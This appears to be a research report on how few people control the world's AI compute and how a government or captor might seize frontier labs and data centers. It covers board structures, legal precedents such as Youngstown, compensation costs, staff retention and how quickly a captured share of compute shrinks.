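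Even so, the trust, not the founders, chooses most of the board, and its trustees have no financial interest in the company. Four of the trust's five seats are filled: Neil Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Richard Fontaine of the think tank CNAS, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. If the trust decides by simple majority, three trustees can pick most of Anthropic's directors. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) notes in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trust agreement isn't public, so the rule could be stricter.

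*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

Formally, 13 people could decide who controls all five frontier labs: Page, Brin, Zuckerberg, Musk, three Anthropic trustees and six directors of the OpenAI Foundation. That is a minimum, and it assumes that everyone else in those companies would accept the result.

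### The limits of a formal vote

OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, and nobody disputed that it had the power to do so. But employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure. Altman was back within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). This is only one case, and the staff had unusually strong leverage because competitors would have hired them. Still, a captor with a majority on a lab's board could easily face the same revolt.

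Chief executives matter for the same reason. At Meta and SpaceX, the person with voting control is also the chief executive and gives the orders. At Alphabet, Sundar Pichai runs the company with less than 1% of the votes, while the founders, Page and Brin, sit on the board. If Pichai refused an order, the founders would have to get the board to replace him, and his successor would still need the cooperation of thousands of engineers.

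The law also limits what directors can give away. They must act in the interests of the company and its shareholders, who can sue them if they don't. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must also weigh the interests of the people its conduct affects. Alphabet's Audit Committee must review any deal between the company and a person who owns more than 5% of a class of its voting stock, and committee members with an interest in the deal can't vote on it. Page and Brin could get around objections by voting out the directors who raised them, since Alphabet's shareholders can remove a director without giving a reason. Rules like these are more likely to delay a determined majority than to stop it.

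### What customers can demand

Chip owners have promised much of their compute to customers. About half of Google's AI compute serves its cloud business, and Oracle rents out most of its chips. Meta has no cloud division, so Zuckerberg could redirect almost all of its compute without breaking customer contracts. Google and Meta together hold 36% of the world total, but a captor who wanted to avoid breaking contracts could use only about 24%, made up of half of Google's compute and all of Meta's.

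PitchBook (2026) reports that SpaceX and Anthropic can each end their compute deal with 90 days' notice. If so, a captor who controlled SpaceX could lawfully cut off Anthropic within three months. Other commitments last much longer. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure, about ten years' worth at its spending rate in the third quarter of 2026.

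A customer whose supplier breaks such a contract can sue for damages or ask a court to order delivery. Either takes time, and the captor would be using the chips in the meantime. A captor who planned to stay within the law for years would have to take these claims seriously, but one who needed the compute for a few months might not care.

### How Hyperion and other joint ventures divide ownership

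Developers or outside investors own part of some data centers xAI built and will own part of Meta's Hyperion campus, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

Meta set up the joint venture for Hyperion in October 2025. Funds managed by Blue Owl Capital took 80%, and Meta kept 20%. The venture owns the buildings and their long-lived power and cooling equipment. Meta manages the construction and leases the whole campus for an initial four years, with options to extend. If Meta leaves within the first 16 years, it may have to compensate the investors for part of any fall in the campus's value.

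A captor who controlled Meta would therefore get the right to use Hyperion but would own only a fifth of the buildings. The right to use the site is enough for a training run that lasts months, and Blue Owl's funds couldn't evict a tenant that paid its rent and kept to the lease. Their ownership would matter more if the captor wanted to sell the campus or keep it after the lease ran out. If a joint venture also owned the chips, the partners might be able to block a transfer of those too.

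Lenders have similar rights. A lender can usually take over a data center pledged as collateral if the borrower defaults. Large loan agreements also often let the lender demand early repayment if the borrower changes hands. Those clauses would make a forced sale of the company expensive, but they may not apply if the same shareholder stays in charge and votes under threat. In that case, the partners and lenders might not know that anything had changed.

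### Is one controlling shareholder easier to capture than a board?

A controlling shareholder gives the captor one person to threaten, bribe or persuade. If Zuckerberg gave in, Meta's other shareholders couldn't overrule him.

But Zuckerberg's votes would also protect him if he refused to cooperate. Even if a captor drove down Meta's share price until investors demanded cooperation, they could not remove him. Musk is even safer at SpaceX, because only a vote of the Class B shares can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director, and he controls that vote. According to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*, this goes further than most founder control, because boards normally keep at least the formal power to dismiss a chief executive.

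No single person can hand over control of Microsoft or Amazon. A captor would have to win over about seven directors without any of them alerting the others, the press or the police. But none of these directors has enough votes to protect their own seat, so a captor with influence over the big investment funds could replace those who resisted, or exploit disagreements among the directors until a majority gave way. The board could then dismiss a chief executive who refused to cooperate.

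Founder control therefore protects a company better than a dispersed board does against money and shareholder pressure, but worse against threats to individuals. Since a seizure relies on coercion, the founder-controlled companies are probably the easier targets. This depends heavily on the founder, though, because a captor would have no other way to win a shareholder vote if the founder refused to cooperate.

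Anthropic's Class F share offers some protection against both problems. Four of the seven founders must agree on how to vote it, and if they can't, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. A captor who won over only three founders would therefore gain nothing from the share. Driving the founders out wouldn't help either, because the share disappears if fewer than three remain for 90 days, and the trust would still choose most of the board.

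## Does a short list of targets make a seizure easier for a government?

A government can give a company orders that most of the staff will feel bound to obey, so it doesn't have to win over directors one by one. The US government could give such orders to the owners of most of the world's AI compute. Because there are so few owners, one or two orders would get it a large amount of compute for its own use. Taking compute away from everyone else is harder. In past takeovers, the number of firms mattered less than whether a law allowed the seizure.

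### How much compute is on American soil?

About 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the US share of high-performance AI compute in 2025 at around 75% and the European Union's at less than 5%. Epoch AI found about three-quarters in the United States and 15% in China as of May 2025, but it counted only known clusters of chips. The two 75% figures may come from the same data, so their agreement is weak evidence for either. The 72% figure is probably the best, because it doesn't depend on which clusters are publicly known.

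A much higher figure, 93%, appears in GSFM's *AI Data Center Compute Capacity, U.S. Versus The Rest Of The World*. GSFM, an Australian investment firm, calls this a share of global compute but names no dataset. It can't be right if China alone has 10%. It would make sense as the US share of a site map like the one from Epoch AI, which consists mostly of American data centers and covers 46% of the world's compute:

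- mapped compute in the United States: 93% × 46% ≈ 43% of the world total
- still needed to reach 72%: 72% − 43% = 29%
- US share of the unmapped compute: 29% ÷ 54% ≈ 54%

The American share could be 93% of mapped compute and 72% of the world's compute if a little over half of the unmapped compute is American.

If the world total is 37 million H100e, the United States has about 27 million. All five sites large enough to complete a frontier run in 100 days are American. Of the nine that could complete one in 200 days, only DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia is outside the United States. Texas has 15 of the 99 sites that Epoch AI has mapped, and Ohio and Virginia have seven each.

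Most other governments have little to seize at home. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that all the major publicly reported AI data centers in Europe together have less compute than Amazon's New Carlisle campus. They found no major operating sites in Australia, Italy or South Korea. China has more, but Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts its share of power capacity at only about 11%, and Chinese chips do less computing per watt.

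### Sites abroad

The seven largest American chip owners held about 78% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, more than the 72% on American soil. If both estimates are right, at least 6% of the world's compute is American-owned but located abroad. At today's total, that would be about 2.2 million H100e, three times what a frontier run needs. The estimates are uncertain enough that the real figure could be close to zero.

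The US government can reach these foreign data centers through their owners. It can order a parent company to redirect or shut them down, and prosecute executives in the US who refuse. The company's engineers could do much of the work remotely. Congress took the same approach to stored data in the CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires American providers to hand over data under a valid order even if they keep it abroad.

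When a data centre is abroad, the host government controls the building and can forbid local staff to obey a foreign seizure order, or take the site itself. Chips are even harder to seize when a foreign company owns them. At Stargate UAE, Washington could refuse licences for new chips, but it couldn't order G42 to hand over the chips already installed.

### Could the companies leave?

A company that feared a seizure might try to move abroad. It would have to take its chips, staff, money and model weights, and according to Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, the president could easily stop it. Carrying chips out of the country counts as an export even if the company sells nothing, and the president can tighten export controls without asking Congress. Smuggling the chips out would also be hard, because a frontier lab would have to move millions of them and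 smugglers usually move a few thousand at a time.

Abandoning the chips wouldn't help the company much either. The government could threaten to cut chipmakers off from American equipment and software if they supplied it. The government could also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which allows the president to freeze assets and block transactions that involve a foreign interest. Any international bank that wanted to do business in the United States would then have to avoid the company.

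This argument is convincing for the chips that companies already have, but less so for new ones. Owners replace their chips every three to six years, so a company that put its new data centers abroad could move most of its compute within a few years without exporting any used chips. Redwood Research expects that even a gradual move would provoke a strong reaction from the US government.

Redwood Research points out that keeping a company in the country is much easier than nationalising it. A government can impose export controls and freeze assets under existing law, but it usually needs a new law to take ownership.

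### What can a president seize without Congress?

The main precedent is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, a 1952 Supreme Court case. The United States was fighting in Korea and the steelworkers' union was about to strike when President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. No statute authorized the seizure, so Truman's lawyers argued that the president's general powers under the Constitution, including command of the armed forces, were enough.

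The Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorised this one. In 1947, Congress had considered giving presidents the power to seize plants in labour disputes and had decided not to.

Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. In his view, a president has the most power when Congress has authorised the action and the least when it goes against Congress's will. When Congress has been silent, the president's power depends on the circumstances. A president who wanted to seize data centers would therefore first look for a statute that authorises it.

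The Defense Production Act of 1950 originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. The president can still require companies to accept contracts for national defence and fill them before other orders, and can allocate materials, services and facilities. The act also protects companies from lawsuits by customers whose orders are delayed as a result. A priority order to a cloud company could give the government a large block of compute without a change of ownership. It is much less clear that the act could force an AI developer to change its model or its terms of use.

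As Redwood Research says, the president cannot seize private property without the consent of Congress, but Congress has already consented in a few narrow cases. Under section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, a president can order supplies for the armed forces and take over the plant of a company that refuses to deliver them. The section covers "articles or materials", and a court might well decide that renting out computing is neither. The Communications Act allows the president to take control of wire communication facilities during a war or threat of war. Whether that covers a data center is also untested.

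Declaring an emergency lets a US president use powers in specific statutes, but it doesn't give the president a general power to take property. The most important of these statutes for companies is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). It requires a threat from abroad and a foreign interest in the property, and it mostly lets the president freeze assets. A freeze could cripple an AI company with foreign investors, but it would not give the government control of the chips.

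Under eminent domain, the government can take private property for public use if it pays fair compensation, normally the market value. Congress has to authorize takings for that purpose and provide the money. Once the government has that authority, a 1931 law lets it become the owner at once by filing a declaration in court and depositing its own estimate of the price. The government and the former owner can then argue over the final sum for years.

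### What would compensation cost?

Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power: $26 billion for servers and networks, and $12 billion for the buildings, land and power supply. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt site with recent Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month. These figures give a rough cost for buying each of the five largest sites and for renting each one during a 100-day training run.

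| Site | Cost to build and equip | Rent for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | $47 billion | $8.2 billion |
| New Carlisle | $39 billion | $6.8 billion |
| Stargate Abilene | $31 billion | $5.4 billion |
| Prometheus | $26 billion | $4.4 billion |
| Fairwater Atlanta | $24 billion | $4.2 billion |
| All five | $168 billion | $29 billion |

The purchase figures are construction costs, but a court would award market value. Used chips are worth less than new ones, but a working site with power and customers can be worth more than it cost to build. Phillips-Robins and colleagues value a typical 100-megawatt site at about $10 billion over twelve years of operation. At that rate, the five sites would be worth about $440 billion, which is probably more than their market value today.

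These rent estimates could easily be too low. At the price per H100e in Google's deal with SpaceX, Colossus 2 would cost about $4.8 billion a month to rent, or $16 billion for 100 days. The estimate for New Carlisle is more likely to be too high, because Amazon's chips do less computing per megawatt than Nvidia's.

A government that wanted a single training run would therefore do better to take temporary control of one site, for perhaps $8 billion to $16 billion, than to buy it. Denial would be far more expensive. If compute worldwide cost as much per H100e as the mapped sites did, compensation for everything on American soil would exceed $900 billion. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put this year's spending by the largest American technology companies at $670 billion, or about 2% of US economic output, so $900 billion would be nearly 3%.

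Buying the companies would cost even more. OpenAI owned almost no chips, but the value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake implies that the whole company was worth about $540 billion at the end of 2025, more than three times the cost of the five sites.

A government acting outside the law could ignore all of this and not pay. It would still need lawyers, bankers and engineers to cooperate, and they would be more willing to do so if the order looked legal.

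### Earlier takeovers

Governments have taken over whole industries before, with anything from one firm to several hundred.

| Takeover | Targets | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US railroads, 1917 | Hundreds of companies | 26 months | Congress set compensation and returned the lines |
| North American Aviation, 1941 | One aircraft plant | About three weeks | The strike ended and the owner got the plant back |
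| Montgomery Ward, 1944 | One retailer, in seven cities | About ten months | An appeals court upheld the seizure |
| US steel, 1952 | More than 80 companies | Eight weeks | The Supreme Court ended it |
| Mexican oil, 1938 | 17 foreign companies | Permanent | The owners received compensation years later |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 | Two mortgage companies | More than 17 years | The government kept control of both |

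The wartime seizures of the railroads and the steel mills are the most useful comparison. Both covered many companies, and in both the existing managers mostly stayed and ran the business for the government. President Woodrow Wilson used a 1916 law that allowed him to take over transport systems in a war, and he kept the railroads for more than two years. There were hundreds of railroads, but that did not prevent the seizure. President Truman had no such law and lost the mills in eight weeks. The more than 80 steel companies won because a court decided one legal question for all of them at once.

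During the Second World War, the US government seized plants dozens of times, usually to end a strike or to make an employer accept a labour ruling. A single stubborn firm could cause a lot of trouble. Sewell Avery, the chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward, refused to leave his office in April 1944, and two soldiers carried him out. When the Army took over more of the company that December, a judge ruled the seizure illegal. The appeals court reversed that decision in June 1945, and the Army returned the business in October, before the Supreme Court could rule.

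Mexico's oil industry was much more concentrated. One of the 17 companies, Mexican Eagle, produced more than half of the country's oil. Despite Mexican Eagle's size, President Lázaro Cárdenas expropriated it along with the others in March 1938, after the companies refused to accept a court-backed pay award. The short list of targets didn't make the takeover painless. The companies responded with a boycott of Mexican oil, and Britain and Mexico broke off relations. The American owners eventually settled for about $24 million, far less than they had claimed.

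The takeover of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac is the best example of a short list making a seizure easier. The two companies owned or guaranteed about half of America's home mortgages, and their regulator took control of both in one weekend. But they were close to collapse, their boards consented, and Congress had strengthened the regulator's powers six weeks earlier. None of the big chip owners is in such a weak position.

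### Do the statistics say anything about the number of firms?

Six famous cases differ in too many other ways to show whether the number of targets mattered. Larger studies of expropriation address other questions. Stephen Kobrin's *Foreign Enterprise and Forced Divestment in LDCs* (1980) counted about 1,500 foreign firms that developing countries took over between 1960 and 1976, in about 500 separate acts. The average was about three firms per act, which suggests that short lists are normal.

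Kobrin's dataset doesn't show that short lists make a takeover more likely. It counts all the firms a country took in one industry in one year as a single act, whether there was one or twenty. It also has no record of takeovers that governments considered but dropped because there were too many firms, or because one was too powerful.

Sergei Guriev, Anton Kolotilin and Konstantin Sonin's *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (2011) found that, from 1960 to 2006, governments around the world were more likely to nationalise oil companies when the oil price was high and political institutions were weak. The study doesn't test whether the number of companies matters either. Its findings still bear on AI, because compute is now very valuable, and a president who could ignore Congress and the courts would face fewer obstacles than Truman did.

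The economist Raymond Vernon argued in 1971 that a foreign investor loses bargaining power once it has built something it can't move, which helps to explain the oil cases. A data center can't be moved, but about two-thirds of its cost is equipment that wears out or becomes obsolete within a few years. A government that seized one would soon need new chips, and the companies that know how to buy and install them would regain some bargaining power.

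### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The frontier lab Anthropic had contracts with the Pentagon that barred the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its dates from the court's opinion, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

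Hegseth then designated Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain under two different laws, and the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that in August a judge in San Francisco struck down the designation under one law as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with it. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one.

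Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Its lawyers argue that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

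The dispute was about contract terms, so it is only weak evidence about a seizure. The Pentagon withheld its own business and tried to make others do the same, which Anthropic says cost it billions of dollars, but it never tried to take Anthropic's weights or chips. Even so, one company with good lawyers kept its terms for months against heavy pressure and won part of its case. The Pentagon could also buy similar models from other labs, an option a government would not have if it needed every lab to comply.

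### Government stakes in AI companies

The Trump administration has also been buying shares in private companies. *Washington's Growing Portfolio* (Hillman, 2026) counts 39 deals worth $27.7 billion between January 2025 and the end of July 2026. By late October, the administration had made 43 deals with more than 40 companies, for about $30 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by 金融界 in *特朗普政府持股版图横跨40多家公司，投入约300亿美元！* (2026). No agency publishes an official list (Ehsan, 2026, *Trump's Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies*), so the counts differ.

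The best-known stake is in the chipmaker Intel. The government paid about $8.9 billion for 9.9% of the company in August 2025, and by October 2026 that stake was worth about $41 billion. Many of the deals also include loans or supply agreements. The courts haven't fully tested the legal basis for some of the deals.

Frontier labs may be the next companies in which the government takes a stake. On 5 June, Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Chen (2026) reported in *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* that the administration was already in talks with OpenAI but that they had not settled the details. A month later, Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US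 government* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested that leading AI companies each give the government 5% of their equity. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake by then, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

A 5% stake would give the government money and perhaps information, but not control. The government couldn't outvote Zuckerberg at Meta or Musk at SpaceX, and the nonprofit parent would still choose OpenAI's board. The stakes matter more as a precedent, because once the government owns shares in every frontier lab, taking a larger stake or a board seat would be a smaller step than it is today.

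### Should the state own frontier AI?

Some people want the government to go much further. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs shouldn't control it. The economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett argued in May for nationalising only parts of the industry, on the grounds that AI is a public good. Senator Bernie Sanders also wants more public ownership than Trump has proposed. Supporters can point out that voters can remove a government but not the four people who hold most of the shareholder votes at three of the largest chip owners.

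Adam Thierer, an analyst who favours free markets, thinks government control of AI would repeat an old mistake. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that every major technological revolution leads to calls for central control in the name of safety, security or jobs. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) attacks the federal stakes as hypocrisy from politicians who used to call their opponents socialists. In *Who should own AI?*, Khanna (2026) responds to Baig and Annett that the state would do better as a referee, with test environments where companies can try new tools.

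If the government put the largest sites and the best models into one national project, anyone who later wanted to seize them would need to take over only that project. The people already in charge of the government would be most able to do so. This seems a stronger objection to public ownership than Thierer's, because it applies even if the state runs AI well. How strong it is depends on how well Congress and the courts could supervise the project, though supervision of private founders is not strong either.

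Others expect the government to gain control gradually, without nationalising anything. It could begin with reporting rules and security requirements, then place officials inside the labs, require permission for large training runs, and finally demand a say in who runs the companies. Redwood Research also considers such measures more likely than expropriation. The events of 2026 mostly fit this view. The government has used contracts, blacklists and small shareholdings, all of which were possible under existing law, and has not tried to seize a data center.

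The count is harder to apply when a government takes control gradually. No single order is decisive, and a company might lose its freedom to refuse without being captured. But each of these measures is easier to impose on five labs than on five hundred. With a few dozen people, an agency could place officials in every frontier lab.

### Fewer orders, but stronger opponents

With a short list of targets, the government has to draft fewer orders, guard fewer sites and coordinate fewer simultaneous actions, so the remaining companies have less time to react. The five largest sites are in five different states, but that is still a small operation compared with running hundreds of railroads.

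The companies on the list are also unusually strong. They can afford the best lawyers, millions of people own their shares through pension funds, and their customers include banks, hospitals and the government. Five chief executives can also agree quickly on a joint lawsuit. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups organise more easily than large ones because each member has a lot at stake and can see whether the others are doing their part.

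A simple calculation shows how these two effects compare. Suppose each company obeys a seizure order with the same probability, independently of the others. The chance of success then depends on how many have to obey:

| What the government needs | Each obeys with probability 50% | Each obeys with probability 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three companies | 87.5% | 99.9% |
| All of five companies | 3% | 59% |
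| All of 20 companies | About one in a million | 12% |

A government that only wants compute for its own use is in the top row. If Google refuses, the government can try Microsoft or Amazon. A short list of large owners helps it a great deal, because only one of them has to agree.

Denial requires every company on the list to obey. If each company has a 90% chance of obeying, five are much more likely to all obey than 20. But this advantage shrinks if large companies are more likely to resist. If each of the five has only about a 66% chance of obeying, they are no more likely to all obey than 20 companies at 90%. Anthropic's refusal suggests that 66% isn't implausibly low for a frontier lab, although one case can't establish a probability.

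Each refusal also matters more when the list is short. Wilson's seizure of the railroads would hardly have suffered if one railroad out of hundreds had refused. If Google alone refused, a quarter of the world's compute and one of the strongest models would stay outside the government's control.

The calculation's weakest assumption is that companies decide independently. They watch each other, and when one gives in, the rest find it harder to refuse. Court rulings link their decisions even more strongly. If a judge rules that the president has no power to seize data centers, all the owners are freed at once, as the steel companies were in 1952. If Congress authorizes seizures, most owners will probably comply, whether there are five or 50.

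## Could the captor use the chips, and how long would the capture last?

Whether a captor who has taken a site or a company can get useful work from the chips depends mostly on the staff. How long the capture stays valuable is mostly a matter of who gets the new chips. If the world's compute kept growing at its recent pace, a captor who got no new chips would lose half of their share of it in about nine months.

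### What turns chips into compute

Colossus 2 draws about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor generates, and its cooling system has to remove nearly all of it as heat. The chips also need a fast network and software that assigns jobs to them and moves work away from those that fail. Administrators control all this with passwords and cryptographic keys. A captor who holds the building but doesn't have these credentials may not be able to start a job.

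Large training runs break down often. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models describes a run on 16,384 H100s that stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Software handled almost all of the interruptions, and only three needed much manual work. A run on 731,000 H100e would use about 290,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, that run would stop about every ten minutes. A captor would need good recovery software from the first day, along with spare parts and people who can diagnose failures.

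To run an existing model, the captor also needs its weights. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive, but labs restrict who can read the files. Cloud companies that run a lab's models for their own customers must have the weights in some form, so the captor might get them by ordering Amazon or Microsoft to hand them over. Otherwise the captor could use an open-weight model, which anyone can download. In June 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best of these had been about four months behind the best closed models since January.

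Here is roughly what each form of seizure would bring:

| Requirement | Occupying a site | Legal order to the chip owner | Coerced change of corporate control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, buildings and internal network | One site | Every site within the government's reach | Every site the company has |
| Power | Only if the supplier cooperates | Existing contracts continue | Existing contracts continue |
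| Access rights and management software | Only with the administrators' help | Yes, if staff obey | Yes, if staff obey |
| Skilled staff | Whoever stays | Most, at least at first | Most, and they may not know about the threats |
| Spare parts | Whatever is in the building | Existing suppliers | Existing suppliers |
| Model weights | Perhaps, if staff can unlock them | The company's own, perhaps its customers' | The company's own, perhaps its customers' |

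A captor who takes a running site avoids the wait for new equipment. Anthropic avoided the same wait by renting Colossus 1. CoreWeave took about three months in early 2025 to install delivered chips and start earning money from them, but only weeks by late that year, according to Epoch AI.

A captor needs much less to shut compute down than to use it. The chips need power, cooling, software and staff, and losing any one of these can stop a site. A captor who only wants to deny the owner use of the chips doesn't need the model weights and needs few engineers. But a shutdown that leaves the chips intact lasts only as long as the captor can keep the owner from restarting them.

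### Legal control without the factories

A dispute over the chipmaker Nexperia shows that a government can gain formal control of a company without controlling its factories. Nexperia is based in the Netherlands and belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech. Its simple, cheap chips go into nearly every electronic control unit in modern cars, according to S&P Global (2025).

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, a rarely used law from 1952, over Nexperia. The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) cites serious governance shortcomings at the company and the risk that its products would be unavailable in an emergency. Euronews (2025) reported that the order let the state block or reverse Nexperia's decisions while daily production continued. The order could last at most a year, according to Loyens &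 Loeff's *Government intervention*.

A court in Amsterdam went further and put the company under almost complete legal control. It suspended the chief executive, appointed a temporary director with decisive authority, and transferred all but one of the shares to a trustee, according to the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025).

But a factory in Dongguan, China, packaged most of Nexperia's chips. Shortly after the Dutch order, China imposed export controls on all of Nexperia's Chinese sites, according to Baker McKenzie's *Dutch government uses rare emergency powers to intervene in Chinese owned Nexperia* (2025). The Chinese unit told its employees that they could refuse instructions from headquarters, and headquarters stopped sending it wafers, the silicon discs that carry unfinished chips. The minister suspended the order on 19 November, after seven weeks,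 though the court's measures stayed in force. By late December, Nexperia had effectively split into two companies, according to Techzine's *Nexperia live blog*. The Chinese unit told customers that it had enough Chinese-made wafers to operate alone throughout 2026.

An American seizure order could fail in the same way at data centers abroad if local staff cut off headquarters' remote access. The problem is smaller for a captor in Washington than it was for the Dutch, because most of the chips are in the United States.

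### Would a captured lab stay at the frontier?

The most detailed argument that coercion would ruin a lab is *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a 2026 essay by jhallard, who worked for several years on the technical side of a frontier lab. It describes a hypothetical dispute in which the US government forces Anthropic to produce a version of its Claude model without certain refusals.

The staff take twice as long as usual to deliver the new model. People stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves. Three or four important researchers leave within a month, and the company has to reorganise their teams. Investors begin to worry that the government will take the company's technology, so the company struggles to raise money for compute it has already ordered. The government offers loan guarantees in return for board seats, and more of the work becomes classified. Customers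 gradually leave, the company loses the usage data that helped train new models, and the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

jhallard's main reason is that much of a lab's knowledge exists only in its researchers' heads. A government can replace a chief executive, but it can't force a researcher to work 80 hours a week or to try their best. Many of the most important researchers are already rich, and since California doesn't enforce non-compete agreements, they can move to a competitor whenever they like. Meta hired researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, and jhallard judged in early 2026 that it still hadn't caught up.

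jhallard calls this a thought experiment, but the 2023 staff revolt at OpenAI makes it plausible. It applies to a government that coerces one lab while the others keep competing. If a captor held all five frontier labs, researchers would have far fewer places to go. A lab also falls behind only if others keep improving, so if the captor kept rivals from improving, a slow lab might still have the best model.

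In some takeovers the staff stayed. Most American railroad and steel managers kept working during the government seizures, but they were running established businesses. Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian nuclear plant that Russian troops occupied in March 2022, is closer to an armed seizure of a data center. Ukrainian operators kept working there under guard, but the plant's staff fell from about 11,500 before the war to about 4,500 by early 2024, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency. That was enough to look after the reactors, but the last one had stopped supplying power in September 2022, in large part because of damage to the power lines.

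Twitter lost about 80% of its employees in the six months after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022, and the service kept running. A captor could probably run existing models with a similarly reduced staff. New research would probably be harder, though xAI's history suggests a lab can rebuild lost knowledge with enough money and chips. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and two years later it released Grok 4, the product of the largest training run Epoch AI lists. But xAI's researchers chose to work there, and a captor might not find researchers willing to work for it.

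Automation could weaken the argument more than any of these cases. jhallard concedes that a lab with 15 executives and largely automated research would be much easier to coerce than one that depends on 200 irreplaceable people. A government might then do best to wait. OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, but this measures how much they use the agents rather than how many people the lab could do without. In October 2026, David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI answered "Not yet" to the question of whether AI could automate AI research.

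AI agents can refuse a captor's orders even though they can't resign. In jhallard's scenario, Claude declines some military and surveillance work because of how Anthropic trained it. A captor with the weights would therefore also need people who could retrain the model without making it worse. Retraining is a much smaller job than developing a new model, and a handful of willing specialists might manage it.

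### How quickly does a captured share shrink?

Suppose a captor takes all five hyperscalers, with about 70% of the world's compute, and gets no new chips. If the world total doubles every D months, the captor's share after t months is:

70% × 2^(−t ÷ D)

According to Epoch AI's *AI chip production*, total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. Epoch AI also finds that the compute sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has doubled only every nine months since 2024.

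Sales and the total stock currently double in about the same time. If the recent trend continues, vendors will sell about 10 million H100e in the last quarter of 2026, then 12.6 million and 15.8 million in the next two quarters. That adds up to 38 million in nine months, slightly more than the 37 million now running.

| Months after the seizure | Captor's share if the total doubles every 7 months | Captor's share if it doubles every 9 months |
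|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 7 | 35% | 41% |
| 9 | 29% | 35% |
| 14 | 17.5% | 24% |
| 18 | 12% | 17.5% |
| 24 | 6% | 11% |

The nine-month column fits the recent data better, but it probably still overstates how fast the captor's share of compute would fall, because the captured companies are the biggest buyers of chips and own many of the half-finished buildings that would have housed new chips. If everyone else kept buying only their usual 30% of production, the captor's share would still be 53% after nine months and 36% after 18. The actual share would depend on how quickly other companies could find the money, buildings and electricity to take over the hyperscalers' orders.

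The captor's share of inference capacity could shrink faster than its share of compute. New chips have improved more in memory and communication than in raw speed, and both matter a lot for agents, which work through long tasks in many steps. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute grew 2.6-fold. At that pace, a fixed stock of chips loses half its share of agent capacity in about five and a half months.

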